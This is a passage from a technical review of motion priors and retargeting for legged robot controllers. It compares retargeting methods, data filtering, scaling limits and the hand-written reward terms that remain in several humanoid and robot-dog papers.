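| SINK | 94.8% | 96.4% | 14.9% | 55.4% | 76.2% |
| PhySINK | 94.8% | 99.9% | 96.8% | 89.7% | 79.5% |

PhySINK removed nearly all of SINK's ground penetration and most of its sliding, but policy success rose by only 3.3 percentage points. SINK beat GMR by 14.5 points despite penetrating the floor in most frames. SINK's poses matched the human's much better, and its feet rarely floated. A tracker can apparently correct a foot that is a centimeter or two too low, while larger errors in pose or height are more damaging. This reading is tentative because it rests on only four methods, which differ in several ways.

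The measured defects also depend on how someone runs the method, because the vertical offset determines whether the policy trains on motions that penetrate the floor or float above it. *ReActor* (Müller, Serifi and colleagues, 2026) found that GMR's output penetrated the floor by more than a centimeter in 53 percent of frames and hardly floated, the reverse of the result above. It describes GMR as applying no height correction during retargeting. In the PHUMA comparison, GMR shifted each whole motion so that its lowest point touched the ground, which prevented penetration but left the feet floating elsewhere in the motion.

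Müller and colleagues also trained G1 tracking policies on AMASS motion retargeted with three methods. Success rates were 89.9 percent with GMR, 95.5 percent with OmniRetarget and 97.5 percent with their own method. *OmniRetarget* (2025) had reported a lead of over 10 percent on earlier methods, whose motion contained significant penetration and foot sliding.

Each of these papers proposes one of the methods it compares. A retargeting method could also score well by making the motion easier to track. *Retargeting Matters* checked for this by asking 20 people which retargeted clip looked closer to the original. They preferred GMR's clips to those from PHC and ProtoMotions, and Unitree's clips to GMR's.

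### Regularizers in the data pipeline

When engineers prepare the data for a motion prior, they bring back some of the penalties the prior is meant to replace. Müller and colleagues retarget motion by training a policy in a physics simulator while adjusting how the human motion maps onto the robot. That policy's reward has 14 weighted terms, including penalties on torque, joint acceleration and changes in action, which help to avoid vibration. PhySINK's penalty on sliding feet also resembles a common term in locomotion rewards.

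Filtering motion data also requires someone to define acceptable motion. Lee and colleagues filtered Humanoid-X, a large collection of motion estimated from internet videos, by discarding clips with too much jerk, too little foot contact, or a center of mass too far from the supporting feet. This reduced the data from 231 to 62 hours, and success on 504 newly recorded videos rose from 39.1 to 79.6 percent. Removing bad examples evidently helped far more than quantity did. But the thresholds are hand-written, and a minimum for foot contact could also reject a good jump.

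A team can apply these criteria once and use the cleaned data for many policies, which is an advantage over reward terms. The policy also can't trade the criteria off against other objectives during training, because they are not part of its reward.

### Bodies unlike the demonstrator's

Even perfect geometry doesn't make a recording suitable for another body. GMR scales the performer's positions to the robot's size but keeps the timing of the recording, and gravity doesn't scale with either. A jump that raises the body by $h$ keeps it in the air for

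$$t = 2\sqrt{2h/g}$$

A person who jumps 40 centimeters high is airborne for 0.57 seconds. For a robot half as tall, the scaled jump is 20 centimeters high and should take 0.40 seconds, but the reference motion still lasts 0.57 seconds. The robot can match the height or the timing, but not both. Walking has a milder version of this problem, because a pendulum half as long swings about 1.4 times as fast, so a human stepping rate may be too slow for short legs.

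A robot's proportions can also cause problems. Müller and colleagues repeated their comparison on Lima, an 84-centimeter humanoid about half as tall as a person but similarly wide. Policy success with OmniRetarget fell to 79.9 percent, from 95.5 on the G1, while success with GMR rose slightly to 91.2. They thought tuning OmniRetarget for each motion might fix its problems. Escontrela and colleagues complained that hand-written rewards also needed tuning, for each robot and skill.

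Their own method simulates contact and gravity but allows an artificial force on the robot's root. Without this force, the policy could not follow motions such as a handstand on a robot that has no hands. The method was more sensitive to the penalty on this force than to any other setting. A high penalty made the motion more realistic but caused failures on difficult clips.

When the team retargeted human motion to ANYmal, a four-legged robot, the reward needed finer tuning. In one example, the robot stopped tracking the person's motion because this reduced its use of the artificial force. This failure is much like that of the biped that stood still under a heavy energy penalty, but it occurs while the reference motion is being made. A policy trained on that reference could follow it perfectly and still not do what the person did.

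Differences in motors and tendons are harder to assess. Escontrela and colleagues suggested that their robot saved energy because evolution had given dogs efficient gaits. This explanation assumes that a gait that is efficient for a dog is also efficient for a machine with electric motors. Their measurements on one robot are consistent with that assumption, but they didn't test the explanation.

### Situations without recordings

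A prior gives little guidance in situations that the clips don't cover. If a push leaves the robot in a position that no clip contains, an ideal discriminator gives zero style reward to both a sensible recovery step and a wild flail until the robot returns to familiar motion.

Stairs are a harder case than the robot dog's unfamiliar speeds, where a slightly faster trot still resembles the recorded one. PHUMA's 73 hours of motion contain only movement on flat ground, without climbing or sitting, so a robot trained on them would have no example of how to lift its foot onto a step. The other reward terms would then have to specify that movement, which is one reason for designers to keep them.

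### A controller for walking, running and getting up

*Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* shows that motion priors can leave much to specify. Its controller is trained with one discriminator that learns from a LAFAN1 clip of a person falling and getting up, and another that learns from a walking clip and a running clip from the same dataset. The design doesn't need a separate controller for each skill, but an operator still has to switch on a fast mode for commands of up to 3 meters per second.

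In exchange, the designers had to write a gate that selects the discriminator during training. It selects the recovery discriminator when

$$|g_z + 1| > 0.6$$

where $g_z$ is the vertical component of gravity measured in the robot's frame, equal to −1 when the robot is upright. The paper says that this corresponds to a tilt of about 37 degrees. But at a tilt of $\theta$, $g_z = -\cos\theta$, so the condition is $\cos\theta < 0.4$, or a tilt of more than 66 degrees. The angle whose sine is 0.6 is 37 degrees, so the paper may have confused the vertical component with the horizontal one.

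The difference between the formula and the description affects what the policy learns. A robot leaning at 50 degrees earns style reward for resembling a person walking or running under the formula, but for resembling a person getting up under the description. The discrepancy did not stop the real robot from getting up from both its front and its back, but better recordings could not have corrected it.

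The designers also had to decide how walking gives way to running. They divide the commanded speed by a maximum speed and use the result as the probability of drawing an example from the running clip. If the maximum were 3 meters per second, half the examples at 1.5 meters per second would show running, although people normally walk at that speed.

The reward still has hand-written terms for smoothness, posture, energy use and falls, besides the term for following commands. The added style reward has a weight of 0.5. The paper reports no version without the prior or without the hand-written terms, so its demonstrations don't show how much either contributed.

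*Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* publishes its full reward, which makes a count possible:

| System | Hand-written terms beside the prior | Choices that came with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Escontrela and colleagues, robot dog | 2, both for matching velocity | Dog clips, retargeting, features, two weights |
| *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery*, humanoid | 5 groups of terms | Three clips, two discriminators, tilt gate, rule for mixing clips |
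| *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control*, walking | 21 | Clips, joint-position features, five-step window, style scale of 5 |
| *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control*, getting up | 24 | Separate clips and discriminator, style scale of 50 |

The robot dog is the best example of a motion prior replacing reward terms, because only the velocity terms are left. The humanoid's walking reward has 21 terms, more than the 15 in the robot dog's hand-designed baseline reward.

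Many of the humanoid's extra reward terms cover what its discriminator can't detect. The discriminator receives 20 joint positions over five steps, and the hand-written terms penalize slipping feet, collisions, torque and a tilted body. Other terms overlap with the prior. The walking reward penalizes arm joints for leaving their default pose, which partly works against any arm swing in the clips. Balancing this penalty against the prior is the same kind of tuning that motion priors were supposed to avoid.

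### Natural-looking motion that isn't safe

A motion prior rewards resemblance to its reference motions, which is different from safety, efficiency or what the designer intended. The difference can be hard to notice when a robot's posture looks normal.

For example, Lee and colleagues ran push tests on AMP and their dynamics-based prior, ADP, both of which came from the same computed trajectories. In one test, they pushed the simulated robots sideways.

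The AMP robots returned to their commanded speed and, in the team's judgment, recovered their visible posture. But their bodies kept rocking by about 10 to 15 degrees for almost two seconds, with rotation rates that peaked above 100 degrees per second. The ADP robots settled within about 1.5 seconds, with a tilt error below 3 degrees.

Part of the reason may be that a push appears late in joint motion. A push changes the body's momentum at once, but the joints move only as the robot responds. The deviation from normal motion reached half its peak after 20 milliseconds in the dynamics features and 160 milliseconds in the joint features.

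ADP doesn't constrain posture, so the designer has to decide whether posture or recovery matters more, or accept the added burden of using both sets of features. The designer can't make that choice from the trajectories.

### Which mistakes are easier to find

On this evidence, motion priors relocate more of the specification than they eliminate, but some of it moves into reference clips, where flaws are easier to catch before training. A team can watch a clip and measure floating or sliding automatically before training a policy. A reward for matching a commanded speed looks reasonable, and its designer may not discover that it permits a vibrating gait until after training.

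Some data errors can also be fixed without retraining the policy or changing its reward. In *Retargeting Matters*, a policy trained on PHC's version of a turning motion succeeded in only 14 percent of trials in the second simulator. The same policy succeeded every time when the reference started 49 frames later, from a pose that the robot could reach safely.

This advantage shrinks as the library grows. Nobody can watch hundreds of thousands of clips closely, so large collections depend on filters, which catch only the defects that someone thought to measure. The brief waist jumps in GMR's dance show that a small defect can remain hidden even when a policy scores 96 percent in its training simulator.

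Features missing from a discriminator's inputs are harder to find than missing reward terms. A reader can scan a reward table and notice that it has no penalty for slipping feet. To find the same gap in a style reward, the reader has to check the discriminator's inputs and work out whether joint positions alone are enough to detect a slip. Fixing the gap may also require contact data that the recordings lack.

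Removing the hand-written reward terms one at a time, while keeping the motion prior, would show which terms the prior makes redundant. Neither humanoid paper in the table reports that experiment. Some of the 21 walking terms may be left over from older rewards, while others may be the only thing preventing a fault that the discriminator can't detect.
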